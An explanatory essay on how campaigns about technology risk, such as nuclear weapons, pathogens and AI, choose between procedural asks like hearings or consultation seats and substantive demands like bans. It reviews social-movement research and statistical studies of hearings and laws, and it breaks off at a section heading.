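# Procedural Asks and Substantive Demands in Campaigns on Technology Risk

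## Two kinds of demand and how their success is measured

Campaigns on technology risk are organised attempts to change how governments, international bodies or companies handle a technology that could do serious harm, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence. Most of what they ask for falls into two kinds. A procedural ask concerns how or where someone makes a decision. Residents near a planned nuclear plant make a procedural ask when they want the licensing authority to hold a public hearing. A substantive demand concerns the decision itself, and the same residents make one when they tell the authority to refuse the licence. Demands for bans, limits and licensing requirements are substantive, and so are demands to defeat a bill. A blocking campaign, which tries only to stop a rule someone else has proposed, therefore makes a substantive demand.

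### A ladder of four asks

Procedural asks vary widely in how much they commit the other side to. It helps to rank them by this measure, with the substantive demand at the top.

| Rung | What the campaign asks for | What the body has committed itself to if it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | An agenda slot: formal time for the issue in a hearing, debate or summit session | Spending the time |
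| Access | A consultation seat: a recognised right to comment, advise or speak | Listening, usually more than once, while others decide |
| Mandate | A formal decision to negotiate or draft an agreement | Starting to draft, sometimes in a fixed legal form and by a fixed date |
| Rule | A binding rule: a law, regulation or treaty provision that its subjects must follow | The rule itself, and then enforcement |

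Research on protest uses a similar sequence of stages. The political scientist Paul Schumaker proposed in 1975 that officials can respond to a movement in five stages. Paul Burstein, Rachel Einwohner and Jocelyn Hollander used his scheme, with examples from the United States, in their chapter of *The Politics of Social Protest* (Jenkins and Klandermans 1995). Movement members testify before Congress (access), a member introduces the bill they want (agenda), Congress adopts it (policy), agencies enforce it as the movement wished (output), and the law has its intended effect (impact). Burstein and colleagues think it plausible that each stage takes more resources than the one before. Their "access" includes a single appearance at a hearing, which is only attention on the ladder above, because a hearing may be over in an afternoon, while a seat is lasting. Schumaker's scheme has no separate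 stage for a mandate, but it needs one in international politics, where winning a decision to start drafting a treaty can take years.

A mandate has features of both kinds of demand. It is procedural in form, since it assigns a body to draft something, and a government can vote for the drafting and later refuse to sign the draft. But its wording can settle much of the substance in advance. Diplomats instructed to "consider possible measures" on a weapon can meet for years without deciding whether there should be a rule at all. If they are instructed to negotiate, within two years, a treaty that prohibits the weapon, the mandate already rules out a voluntary code. The United Nations Environment Assembly went some way in this direction in March 2022, when it called for a committee to draft a legally binding agreement on plastic pollution, with a target of the end of 2024. The committee missed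 the date. A mandate can therefore set the legal form and deadline of a result without securing the result, and two campaigns can both announce that they have "won negotiations" when one has secured only talks and the other the outline of a treaty.

A demand for a law that makes AI companies publish their safety plans is substantive, though it looks procedural because the law regulates paperwork and may leave the companies free to decide what the plans contain. The test is whose decisions the procedure governs. Campaigners who want a seat on a board that licenses AI models are trying to change how the state decides, whereas a demand for compulsory publication asks the state for a specific rule that companies must obey, even though that rule may be weak.

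### Acceptance, advantages and the scholars' categories

Sociologists drew a similar distinction half a century ago, but between results rather than requests. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson scored a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 on two measures. The first was acceptance, meaning whether the group's opponents had come to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". *Activists and activism success* (Rye, 2024) lists the signs he looked for as consultation, negotiation, formal recognition and inclusion. The second was new advantages, meaning gains for the people on whose behalf the group campaigned. Combining the two measures gives four outcomes, which *Conceptualising Success and Failure for Social Movements* (Saeed, 2009) sets out much as follows.

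| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response: the group gains recognition and the changes it sought | Co-optation: the group gains recognition and nothing else |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption: the changes come, but the group gets no recognition | Collapse: neither |

The usual worry about procedural asks is co-optation. A group can sit on an advisory committee for a decade and report every meeting as progress while the policy stays the same. Gamson's table gives the two measures equal weight, but Saeed reports that the sociologist Edwin Amenta and colleagues thought new advantages should count for more, since acceptance does not inevitably lead to a solution. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied movements of the American poor, went further. In Rye's account, they held that well-organised campaigns tend to compromise with the establishment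 or disappear into it, so acceptance is a sign of failure. That is too strong as a general rule, because Gamson's category of full response describes groups that won both acceptance and new advantages. A campaign can also get the rule it wants without ever getting a seat, which is pre-emption.

Acceptance should also count for less where states grant it readily. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) observe in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that democratic states generally recognise the organisations that challenge them, so researchers now seldom study acceptance and pay more attention to whether challengers obtain positions in the state by election or appointment. An invitation to testify before a legislature is therefore weak evidence of influence, while a seat in an international body that has been closed to outsiders is probably stronger evidence.

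Herbert Kitschelt, a political scientist who compared movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, distinguished procedural, substantive and structural impacts in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, matches the procedural kind to Gamson's acceptance and the substantive kind to new advantages. Gamson had left out structural impacts, which are changes in the conditions under which movements act. Giugni's example is the fall of a government. Burstein and colleagues give a less dramatic example, in which some groups changed the concept of legal standing, the test of who may bring a case, and so made it easier for many other organisations to sue their opponents in American federal courts. This procedural gain stayed in place after the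 campaign ended, and anyone could use it. A single hearing has neither property, so calling both "access" hides most of what makes the change in standing valuable.

The German sociologist Claus Offe classified success differently in his chapter *Challenging the boundaries of institutional politics*. As Suh (2012) explains in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, Offe called success substantive when decisions match a movement's demands, procedural when the movement takes part in making policy, and political when parties, governments or state institutions recognise the movement as representing a collective interest. His scheme thus splits Gamson's acceptance into participation and recognition. A movement can have recognition without participation, for example when ministers praise a group in speeches but never show it a draft policy.

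Authors use these labels differently. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, an undated course text, classifies government hearings and new laws as substantive outcomes and inclusion in decision-making as a structural one. Anyone comparing success rates across studies has to check how each author classified hearings.

### Why success rates mislead

A hearing is easier to win than a ban. A committee chair can grant a hearing alone, without granting anything else, while a ban needs a majority, usually against an industry that will fight it. In an invented example, 80 of 100 campaigns that ask for a hearing get one, and 10 of 100 that ask for a ban get one. The hearing campaigns have eight times the success rate, but if only five of them are eventually followed by a binding rule, the ban campaigns did twice as well measured by rules. Timing also affects the comparison. A hearing can happen within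 months and a treaty may take ten years, so an early count overstates the relative success of procedural asks.

Access and policy need separate scores because on a single scale of "success", many hearings can make up for the lack of a law. The two may also have partly different causes. Burstein and colleagues found that most of the factors associated with access were also associated with policy, but they warned against reading much into this because a group normally has to gain access before it can change policy. Any list of groups with access therefore includes both those that stopped there and those that went on to change policy. Some factors seemed to help with access alone. Large groups in Gamson's sample won acceptance more easily without doing much better on policy, and a 1978 study by Carol Mueller found that violent protest brought symbolic reassurance more readily than real change.

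Even within policy, the choice of measure can change a finding. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb compares two studies of how the American civil rights movement affected equal employment laws. One counted the sponsors of bills and found no influence of protest, while the other scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence.

The hardest thing to know is what would have happened without the campaign. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Greenpeace called a boycott, drivers in Germany avoided Shell's petrol stations, and the company gave up the plan. Even in this seemingly clear case, Giugni (1998) points out in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, no one can rule out in advance that a third party, perhaps a politician, caused the retreat. Sometimes data show that a movement did not cause the change credited to it. Sarah Soule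 and colleagues, whose work Suh describes, tested the common claim that the women's movement in the United States had increased support in Congress for women's issues between 1956 and 1979. They concluded that the link was spurious because the growing number of women in paid work had both helped the movement and improved women's position.

Adding a baseline changes the invented figures above again. If four in every 100 comparable issues end in a binding rule without a campaign, the hearing campaigns added one rule and the ban campaigns added six. But if the ban campaigners picked issues on which a ban was already coming, they may have added nothing. Campaigners tend to ask for what they think they can get, so the difference between the two groups may come from the issues rather than the asks.

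Many campaigns make both kinds of demand, which makes their success harder to measure. American movements on behalf of homeless people have sought both seats on city policymaking committees and more public money for shelters. When the money comes, it is hard to tell which request produced it, or whether the seat helped to win it. A public demand may also be a bargaining position. Rye gives the example of a union that asks for a larger pay rise than it hopes to get, and by the same logic a group that calls for a total ban may be content with a licensing system. Burstein and colleagues deal with this by counting only the goals that organisations state in public. This is sensible, since outsiders can check those goals and opponents respond to them, but it can miss partial success. The Townsend Movement of the 1930s wanted the federal government to pay every American aged sixty or over $200 a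 month. Its plan never passed, so it failed by its stated goal, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave older Americans much of what the movement wanted.

Published case histories also favour successful campaigns. Kolb notes that researchers have written many studies of the Brent Spar campaign but very few detailed accounts of campaigns that failed. A procedural ask that led to a treaty is likely to have a published history, but most of the many that led only to a meeting do not.

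### Four questions for every case

None of these problems has a complete remedy, but asking the same four things about each campaign keeps the worst of them in view:

1. What did the campaign ask for, in its own public words, and on which rung of the ladder?
2. What did the other side grant?
3. Did a binding rule follow?
4. Who could veto the result?

The list includes the veto because a body can grant only what is in its power. A president, an upper chamber or a court may hold a veto, and in bodies that work by consensus, any one participant can stop a decision. A procedure that appears generous may also leave a veto in place. When France's Socialist government of the early 1980s allowed local referendums on nuclear power projects, regional political bodies could overrule the result. Kitschelt adds that the government and the electricity utility threatened uncooperative regions with economic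 hardship.

The campaign against India's Sardar Sarovar dam succeeded by one measure and failed by another. The Narmada Bachao Andolan, a movement of people whose homes and land the dam would flood, set out to stop its construction. One of the movement's main aims was to convince the World Bank of the harm the dam would do. The Bank withdrew, so the movement won outright on that demand. But no rule against the dam followed. The Indian state still wanted to build and, as Saeed recounts, the Bank's departure removed the outside pressure that had restrained it. India's Supreme Court eventually approved construction.

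## Why each approach might work: the theoretical arguments

The Narmada movement persuaded the World Bank to withdraw but still lost, because the Indian state made the final decision on the dam. Any campaign that begins by asking for less than its final goal takes a similar risk, since its first success may not lead to the rule it wants. Political scientists and sociologists have several theories about when early successes do lead to rules. They mostly agree that access is easier to win than a rule, but disagree about what happens to a campaign once it has access.

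### Access as the route to policy

In *Social Movements and the Policy Process* (1993), Rochon and Mazmanian tried to explain why taking part in social movements was becoming more popular even though the movements often failed to change policy, despite impressive displays of public support. They distinguished three ways a movement can succeed: changing policy, gaining participation in the policy process, and changing social values. They suggested that participation is the most effective path to influence over policy, because authorities are often more willing to include a movement than to accept its demands. They compared the nuclear freeze movement, which sought a change of policy and failed, with the movement to control hazardous wastes, in which environmentalists influenced policy by taking part in regulatory decisions.

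The argument for procedural asks has two steps, and either could fail. First, officials must see little to lose by including their critics, which is plausible because officials still make the decision. Second, the critics must use their place to change what officials decide, and the usual explanation is that they do this by providing information. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) point out in *Where and How Do Movements Matter* that movement organisations that employ scientists, lawyers and lobbyists can become stable partners in policymaking, because they supply evidence and sometimes help to draft legislation and regulations. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* adds that protests draw legislators' attention to neglected issues, while testimony helps Congress choose policy instruments that can achieve its goals.

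Hazardous waste suits this mechanism well. Regulators make many small decisions about sites and permits, and a movement can hardly organise a march over each one, but a group with a consultation seat can comment on all of them. A freeze on nuclear weapons was a single large decision for the heads of two governments. Because the two movements differed in much more than their demands, comparing them illustrates the theory better than it tests it. The mechanism's two steps are also in tension. Officials grant seats easily because they keep control, which is also the reason to doubt that a seat will change much.

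### Attention as a precondition

Agenda-setting theory gives a more general reason to start with a procedural ask. Governments face far more problems than they can consider. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Lewallen, 2024) argues that any decision requires a "serial shift", from handling many issues at once in separate committees and offices to concentrating on one. Without this shift, an issue may get minor adjustments, but a large change is unlikely.

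The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built their theory of "punctuated equilibrium" on this limit. Small communities of specialists, officials and interest groups handle most policy most of the time. Baumgartner and Jones call a community dominated by one interest a policy monopoly, and a favourable public image usually supports it. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had a policy monopoly while people associated the technology with economic progress and technical expertise. According to Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, the monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. New participants then felt entitled to intervene, and most newcomers to an issue want change.

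Federal crime policy shows how fast policy can change after that. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which of the three trends came first, since each fed the others. Importantly for campaigners, they also caution that a place on the agenda is necessary for major change but does not guarantee it, because opponents often weaken reforms when the time comes to decide.

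John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why an issue gets attention at one moment and not another. It describes three separate streams: problems that people want government to solve, proposals that experts and advocates have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and interest-group pressure. An issue gets its chance when the streams meet in a short "policy window", often after a crisis or a change of government. Kingdon's model deals mainly with how issues reach the agenda, and later scholars have tried to explain why so many go no further. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes work by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that separates an agenda window, which ends with a proposal, from a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers matter. A campaign that plans only for the agenda window may get its issue considered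 but be unprepared for the vote.

A campaign may also get the wrong part of its issue onto the agenda. Signé describes a 2024 study in which Daniel Schiff compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Congress's attention followed the public's on AI's economic effects but not on its ethics. A campaign concerned with AI ethics could therefore ask for a hearing on AI and get one about jobs.

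### Early stages and late stages

King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, argue that movements should have most influence early in the lawmaking process. Under their theory of "legislative logic", which Brayden King developed further with Sarah Soule, each stage has stricter rules and greater consequences than the one before. Meeting the stricter rules uses up a movement's limited resources. The greater consequences lead some early supporters to back out, because a member can please campaigners by introducing their bill and lose little if it dies in committee, but a vote for final passage may bring the bill into force. In the suffrage campaigns they studied, the movement's tactics and organisation had more effect on whether legislators took up a bill than on how they voted on it.

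The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the United States Constitution, shows how much stricter the rules can get. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Equal Rights Amendment* (2006), it was first introduced in Congress in 1923 and did not pass until 1972. It then needed ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 could stop it by doing nothing. By 1982, time had run out with the amendment three states short.

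*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) examined government activity over several decades in Belgium, Denmark and the United States. In all three countries, decisions took more effort to reach at the final stages, such as budgets, than at the early stages, where governments take in information. At the stages that took more effort, change came more in bursts, with long periods of almost no movement and a few very large shifts. The paper compares this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates still while pressure builds. If the comparison is right, a campaign for a binding rule may look like a failure for years before it succeeds, while a campaign for hearings will have results to show its donors every year.

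The stage argument leaves open whether a hearing makes a law more likely. It could be just a step that every law must go through, adding nothing to the chances of an issue that would have got a hearing anyway. Johnson and colleagues suspect that hearings do more. They argue that hearings inform the whole of Congress and let members develop proposals that are available when conditions for major change arrive. On that view, another hearing is worth holding even if earlier ones led to no law.

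### How access can fail

Co-optation is the main theoretical objection to procedural asks. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson explain how it can leave a group weaker than it was before being invited in. A group that accepts a seat appears to endorse the process. Its supporters and the press stop seeing it as independent, so its criticism carries less weight and officials can safely ignore it. This may also deter officials from co-opting groups, because a group that has lost its credibility cannot lend them any.

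Co-optation can also change the institution that does the co-opting. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency in the American South that gave established local farming interests a say in its work to secure their support. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, Selznick (2015) warned organisations against letting co-optation compromise too many of their positive goals. Campaigners brought inside an institution might therefore be able to change it. But a campaign whose only asset is a good argument is in a weaker position than the farming interests, which already had power in the region and whose support the Authority needed.

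Seats can also divide a movement. Johnson and colleagues describe the "radical flank effect", in which officials who fear a movement's radicals make concessions to its moderates to co-opt them. The moderates may gain something real, but they then also have a reason to defend the process against their former allies.

Even a forum with sincere founders can cause delay. Public attention fades within months and a working group can last for years, so the forum may outlive the pressure that created it. The meetings also use up staff and money. In interviews for Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues' *Issue Advocacy and Interest-Group Influence* (2001), a lobbyist for a large trade union said the union had spent about half its lobbying resources over three years opposing three trade measures, against its own wishes. A small group that must attend every session of an advisory process faces the same problem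 with a smaller budget.

Some organisers do mean to absorb pressure. Signé summarises research by Livia Johannesson and Martin Qvist on how people who design a decision process can shape its result. They can control who takes part in order to neutralise opponents, keep attention away from the controversial parts, and present a proposal in small steps so that participants commit before they see the whole. Governments can do much the same with timing. When the United States moved to grant China permanent normal trade relations, the administration settled China's position with international trade bodies before going to Congress. Supporters could then present the vote as a formality, and the unions and environmentalists who opposed it complained that they had lost control of the debate. The terms of a seat therefore matter, because a forum is harder to use against a campaign if it has a deadline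 and the power to decide, and if a walkout would embarrass officials.

### The case for naming the rule

A specific demand makes refusal visible. A minister can welcome a consultation on dangerous pathogens without committing to anything, but a legislator who votes against a licensing bill leaves a record that voters can check. This advantage is lost if a committee chair never schedules the bill, and campaigners may then need a procedural ask to bring their substantive demand to a vote.

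Kingdon's theory is usually used to argue for seeking attention first, but it also supports having a text. Policy windows close quickly, so a proposal must be ready when one opens. The Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* says that getting a proposal onto the short list typically takes time and many tactics, and that proposals do better when they look technically feasible, affordable and compatible with decision makers' values. In an extract that the Commons Library offers to campaigners, the same guidance says that funding research to define a problem is less likely to work without also advocating a proposal to go with it.

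A text also gives allies something to support together. Baumgartner and colleagues found in their lobbying interviews that advocates avoid issues they expect to go nowhere, which helps ensure that they do. A winnable proposal can reverse this. In the late 1990s few people in Washington cared about sulphur in petrol. When research showed that cleaner engines needed fuel with much less sulphur, environmental groups and car makers formed an unlikely alliance, convinced each other that they could win, and got members of Congress to signal their support to the Environmental Protection Agency. In December 1999 President Clinton signed rules that cut the permitted level to a tenth of what it had been. A general call for hearings on air quality would have given the car makers much less reason to join.

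Substantive demands can also anchor a bargain, since negotiators often settle somewhere between their opening positions. A campaign that opens by asking for a meeting shows the other side that it would settle for little. But officials can dismiss a demand that seems absurd without making a counter-offer.

Campaigns to defeat a bill should succeed more often than campaigns to pass one, even when both sides have equal resources. A bill must survive every stage, so its opponents need to stop it only once. The friction that Baumgartner and colleagues measured in three countries also favours whoever defends existing policy.

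### What a specific text costs

Companies can see from a draft law what they stand to lose, whereas a hearing threatens nobody in particular. Baumgartner and colleagues observed that attention sometimes provokes a counter-mobilisation that does a campaign more harm than good in the long run. A precise text should make this more likely because opponents know what to organise against. It can also split supporters, since people who agree that a technology is dangerous may discover during drafting that some of them want a ban and others want licensing.

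Their account of a small dispute over Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, shows two further disadvantages. Congressional staff had copied a list of approved providers from legislation on hospitals into legislation on nursing homes. The list left out clinical social workers, who had been providing much of the mental health care in nursing homes at lower rates than psychiatrists. The staff admitted that this was probably a mistake, and even the rival professions agreed that it could harm patients. But when the social workers' allies proposed a specific correction, budget analysts had to estimate its cost. They counted the cost of treating people who were going without care, but ignored the benefit to patients and the savings from using cheaper staff. Their estimate became a serious obstacle to the correction.

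The original error illustrates a risk of writing rules for a fast-moving technology. A wrong clause can remain in force long after people recognize the mistake, because the same obstacles that made the law hard to pass also make it hard to amend. A procedural ask carries less of this risk, since it leaves the content open until people know more.

### Illustration: a chain of chances

Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign has a 0.6 chance of winning an agenda slot, a 0.3 chance of a negotiating mandate if it gets the slot, and a 0.3 chance of a binding rule if it gets the mandate. Its chance of a binding rule is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054, or about one in nineteen.

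The most important question is whether how a campaign gained access affects its later chances. If Rochon and Mazmanian are right, having a group on the inside might raise each of the two later probabilities to 0.4. If groups are usually co-opted, each might fall to 0.2.

| Route | Chance of a binding rule | Rules per 1,000 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural, later steps at 0.2 | 2.4% | 24 |
| Procedural, later steps at 0.3 | 5.4% | 54 |
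| Procedural, later steps at 0.4 | 9.6% | 96 |
| Direct demand, long odds | 2% | 20 |
| Direct demand, moderate odds | 5% | 50 |
| Direct demand, good odds | 10% | 100 |

The campaign wins its slot equally often in all three procedural rows, so you can't tell from its record on hearings which row it is in. Winning slots more often also helps only up to a point. If each later step had a 0.3 chance of success, even a campaign that always got its slot would end with a rule 9% of the time.

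The chain costs less on average because a campaign can stop when a step fails. If each step costs one unit, average spending is 1 + 0.6 + 0.18 = 1.78 units. A direct campaign that spends three units whatever happens would need about a 9% chance of success to win as many rules per unit spent. However, a direct demand also has to go through stages, since a body must take up a bill before it can pass it. Its odds of success are therefore also the product of the odds at each stage, probably with a harder first step and perhaps with easier later ones.

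### Illustration: the consensus rule

If 128 states must agree on a treaty text by consensus, and each has an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none objects is 0.99^128, or about 28%. If the campaign needs consensus twice, once for the mandate and once for the text, its chance of success falls to about 8%.

Under a two-thirds vote, the same states need 86 votes in favour, so 43 objections would block a proposal. If each state has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance of 43 objections is negligible. Even at 25%, the vote would succeed about 98% of the time, while consensus would be practically impossible.

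The states with the most to lose object, and they keep objecting. If objections were random, three attempts would give delegates a 62% chance of at least one agreement. A single determined opponent reduces that to zero however many times they meet. This is the reason for moving to a forum that decides by vote, which is itself a procedural ask. But a vote cannot make the opponent join the treaty, so a campaign may go from having no rule to having one that leaves out the state it most wanted to bind.

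### What the theories predict

All of these theories are consistent with campaigns winning hearings more often than bans, so a high success rate for hearings doesn't favor any one of them. Researchers can tell the theories apart by what happens later.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access as a route to policy (Rochon and Mazmanian) | Groups with consultation seats obtain more binding rules than similar groups without them | Seats make no difference to the rules that follow |
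| Agenda-setting theory | Major rules seldom arrive without a rise in formal attention beforehand, though most attention leads to no rule | Major rules often pass with no earlier attention |
| Stage argument (King and colleagues) | Campaigns affect hearings and the introduction of bills more than final votes | Campaigns affect final votes as strongly |
| Co-optation | Groups with seats soften their demands or lose credibility while policy stays the same | Groups with seats keep both, and policy moves |
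| Case for substantive demands | Campaigns with a specific text get more rules, often weaker than the text, and meet more opposition | Campaigns without a text get as many rules |

Co-optation and slow success can look alike for a long time. A group that has held a seat for five years without winning a rule fits either explanation, and if policy does come in bursts, a decade without new rules is weak evidence of failure. The group's behavior in the meantime is better evidence. Slow success remains possible if the group still states its original demand in public and would leave if the talks stalled. If it has begun to describe the meetings themselves as the achievement, co-optation is more likely.

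## Statistical studies of hearings and laws

The theories disagree mainly about what happens after a campaign wins access, and data on many campaigns can test that better than single case histories. But none of the main studies directly compares procedural and substantive demands. That would require following the same groups as they asked for a hearing on some occasions and a specific rule on others. The researchers instead counted hearings and laws by year, followed bills through legislatures, listed witnesses, or tracked the issues lobbyists worked on. Their data show what movements got at each stage but little about what the movements had asked for.

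### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson's data on American protest groups are the most relevant because he scored access ("acceptance") and policy ("new advantages") separately for each group. Of his 53 groups, 20 won both, 22 won neither, and six won new advantages without acceptance. Co-optation, meaning acceptance without new advantages, was the rarest outcome, with five groups. Among the 25 groups that won acceptance, 80% also won new advantages, compared with 21% of the other 28.

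The four totals fit the idea that access leads to policy well, but they do not show which came first. An employer who concedes a union's demands usually has to deal with the union from then on, so acceptance can follow from a substantive win. A group may also win both because it is large and well run.

Gamson found that groups seeking to replace their opponents, for example by removing a government or an owner, rarely won anything, and that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. A single-issue group could be asking for either a hearing or a ban, so the second finding supports narrow goals but does not show whether procedural or substantive demands succeed more often.

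### Environmental hearings and laws, 1961 to 1990

In the 2006 draft of their study, Johnson and colleagues examined how the American environmental movement affected Congress. Over 30 years, they counted the environmental hearings held each year, which ranged from 13 to 180, and the environmental laws passed, which ranged from 1 to 31. They measured the movement by the number of national environmental groups in a directory of associations, the number of protests that the *New York Times* reported, and the number of "insider" events, such as lawsuits and press conferences, that the same newspaper reported. They also controlled for public opinion, media attention, air pollution, election years and the strength of the Democratic Party.

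Johnson and colleagues used lagged variables, which are earlier values, here usually from the previous year, that help to predict this year's outcome. Because they lagged their measures of the movement, a protest in 1969 could help to explain a hearing in 1970, but not the reverse. They also used the previous year's hearings as a predictor. Committees tend to return to the same topics, so a busy year often follows a busy year whatever campaigners do. A hearing may also help lead to a law the following year.

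In the simpler versions of the model, all three measures of the movement predicted more hearings. Once the model included the previous year's hearings, protest no longer predicted more hearings, but the number of groups still did. In the fullest version, 100 more national groups were associated with about 48% more hearings the next year, with a plausible range of about 16% to 89%.

The results for laws were different. Ten more insider events were associated with about 30% more laws before the model included the previous year's hearings, but only about 2% more afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of the number of groups also disappeared, and protest alone never had a clear effect. The previous year's hearings did have a clear effect, with ten more hearings associated with about 20% more laws.

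Johnson and colleagues think the movement may have influenced laws indirectly, by helping to produce hearings that then helped to produce laws. The movement's own effect on laws vanished when the model controlled for hearings, as it should if the movement worked entirely through them. But it would also vanish if the movement had merely grown at times when Congress was already interested in the environment. The controls for public opinion and media attention make this less likely but do not rule it out. The congressional calendar could also explain the link between hearings and laws, because each two-year Congress holds more hearings in its first year and passes more laws in its second. The model includes a term for election years, which should remove most of this pattern, and hearings still predicted laws.

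The only sign that the movement directly influenced laws came from the combination of protest and insider tactics. Johnson and colleagues added the product of each year's protests and insider events to their model. A higher product predicted more laws, so each kind of activity mattered more when the other was more common. Protest also had a more positive effect on legislation under Republican presidents than under Democrats, the movement's usual allies. The data cannot show whether protest backfires when allies hold power or works better when they do not.

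The fullest model estimates eleven quantities from thirty yearly observations, which is fewer than three years of data for each, so a single unusual year can shift the results. The predictors also rose together. The number of groups and the previous year's hearings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, so the model can separate their effects only by relying on the few years in which they diverged. The newspaper data add a bias, because reporters cover marches more readily than lobbying. The count of laws gives a strict law the same weight as a weak one.

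The published version, *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2010), has the same two main results in its abstract. All types of movement activity were associated with more hearings, especially the growth of national organisations, and there was evidence of direct influence on laws only when protest and insider activity were both high. Unlike the draft's abstract, the published one omits the link from hearings to later laws. This may be only for lack of space, but it is the finding that matters most to a campaign for hearings. The draft also prints the same model twice with the rows for pollution and media attention swapped by mistake. This doesn't affect the results for the movement, but the draft's claim that laws became rarer as pollution rose probably applies to media attention instead.

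In a separate study of the same movement, Jon Agnone, one of the three authors, reached a different conclusion about whether protest alone helps to pass laws. According to the environmental news site Grist, he found that each protest raised the likelihood of pro-environmental legislation by 1.2% and that institutional advocacy had limited impact. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) describe his theory as an "amplification model", in which public opinion affects legislation more when there is more protest, and add that researchers have tested such ideas on only a few countries or issues. The disagreement between the two studies is less surprising given that adding one variable to a 30-year series can erase an effect.

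### The women's movement

*Protest Events* (Soule, McAdam and colleagues, 1999), a study of the American women's movement, had more observations and found less evidence of influence. It divided the years 1956 to 1979 into 96 quarters and counted 101 protests and 318 insider events. Neither kind of activity increased the number of congressional hearings on women's issues or of recorded votes in the Senate, but insider events were associated with more recorded votes in the House. The best predictor of all three outcomes was the number of women in paid work relative to men, the factor that in Suh's account made the movement's apparent influence spurious. Soule and colleagues were more cautious, and called for more research before concluding that movements are only a result of social change.

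Two other results from Soule and colleagues matter for procedural asks. More hearings in one quarter went with more protest in the same quarter of the next year, so a hearing may help a movement to mobilise even if the movement did not cause it. But more hearings also went with fewer recorded votes a year later, in both chambers. This seems at odds with the environmental finding, although the two measures differ, since Congress passes many bills without a recorded vote and some recorded votes defeat a bill. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the study had only annual figures for women's employment and the number of women's organisations, and gave all four quarters of a year the same value.

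In *Loud and Clear*, Fassiotto and Soule (2017) returned to the women's movement, using data on protests from 1961 to 1995. They treated protests as signals to lawmakers of what citizens want, and distinguished a signal's strength from its clarity. Their results confirmed earlier findings that stronger signals have more effect, and supported their new argument that protests with clear, focused messages influence lawmakers more than protests with unfocused ones. This could help explain why Soule and colleagues found no effect when they counted protests, since a count combines protests with clear and unclear messages.

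The finding doesn't favor substantive demands over procedural asks, because both can be clear. "Hold a hearing on equal pay" is as clear as "pass the equal pay bill", and both are clearer than "respect women". It is a reason to avoid taking many demands to one march. The finding concerns congressional attention, so it doesn't show that clear messages produce laws.

Studies of state legislatures have followed individual proposals through each stage. After the suffrage study by King and colleagues, Soule and King applied the same approach to state ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment. Johnson and colleagues summarize the two studies as finding that the women's movement had a significant effect on legislative agendas and a minimal one on passage. Following each bill separately avoids a weakness of yearly totals, which can't show whether one year's hearings concerned the same proposals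 as the next year's laws. But the approach considers only whether a bill gets past an early stage, so it can't show whether more attention at that stage improves the bill's later chances.

Nearly all of this evidence is American. One exception is *The complex agenda-setting power of protest*, a study of Belgium by Walgrave and Vliegenthart, who concluded that protest affects the political agenda both directly and through intermediate stages.

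### Who testifies when there is a bill

Scott Ganz and Sarah Soule studied when committees invite environmental groups to speak. As they explained on LegBranch, they recorded every organisation that testified at environmental protection hearings in the House of Representatives from 1988 to 2014. On average, about one more environmental group testified at hearings on a specific bill than at exploratory or investigatory ones. The difference was smaller for other kinds of organisation. Ganz and Soule concluded that legislators turn to environmental groups for expertise when writing law.

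Ganz and Soule illustrated the pattern with two hearings that the same committee held in 2011. One was about drilling for oil in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, with no bill under discussion, and the witnesses included an environmental group, a labour union and a transport company that served the oil industry. The other considered three bills to protect tigers, apes, turtles and other species, and four of the six witnesses came from groups that they classed as environmental. But the hearings differed in other ways too. The committee's chairman wanted more oil production, and few industries have a stake in protecting turtles. Committees choose their witnesses, so a chairman who has already decided to protect a species will probably invite people who agree.

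In an interview for *It Takes More Than Mass Protests to Drive Change* (Waikar, 2019), Soule contrasted Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protests against economic inequality, with organisations that had "a seat at the table", and argued that lasting change requires working within the system. Her data support a more modest claim, because she and Ganz counted witnesses but did not measure whether the testimony changed the bills.

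Still, their result complicates the order of the ladder, in which attention and access come before a rule. If expert groups get more invitations once a bill exists, a campaign that persuades one legislator to introduce a specific bill may gain access as a result. A campaign that asks for an exploratory hearing, by contrast, may be only one of many groups heard.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

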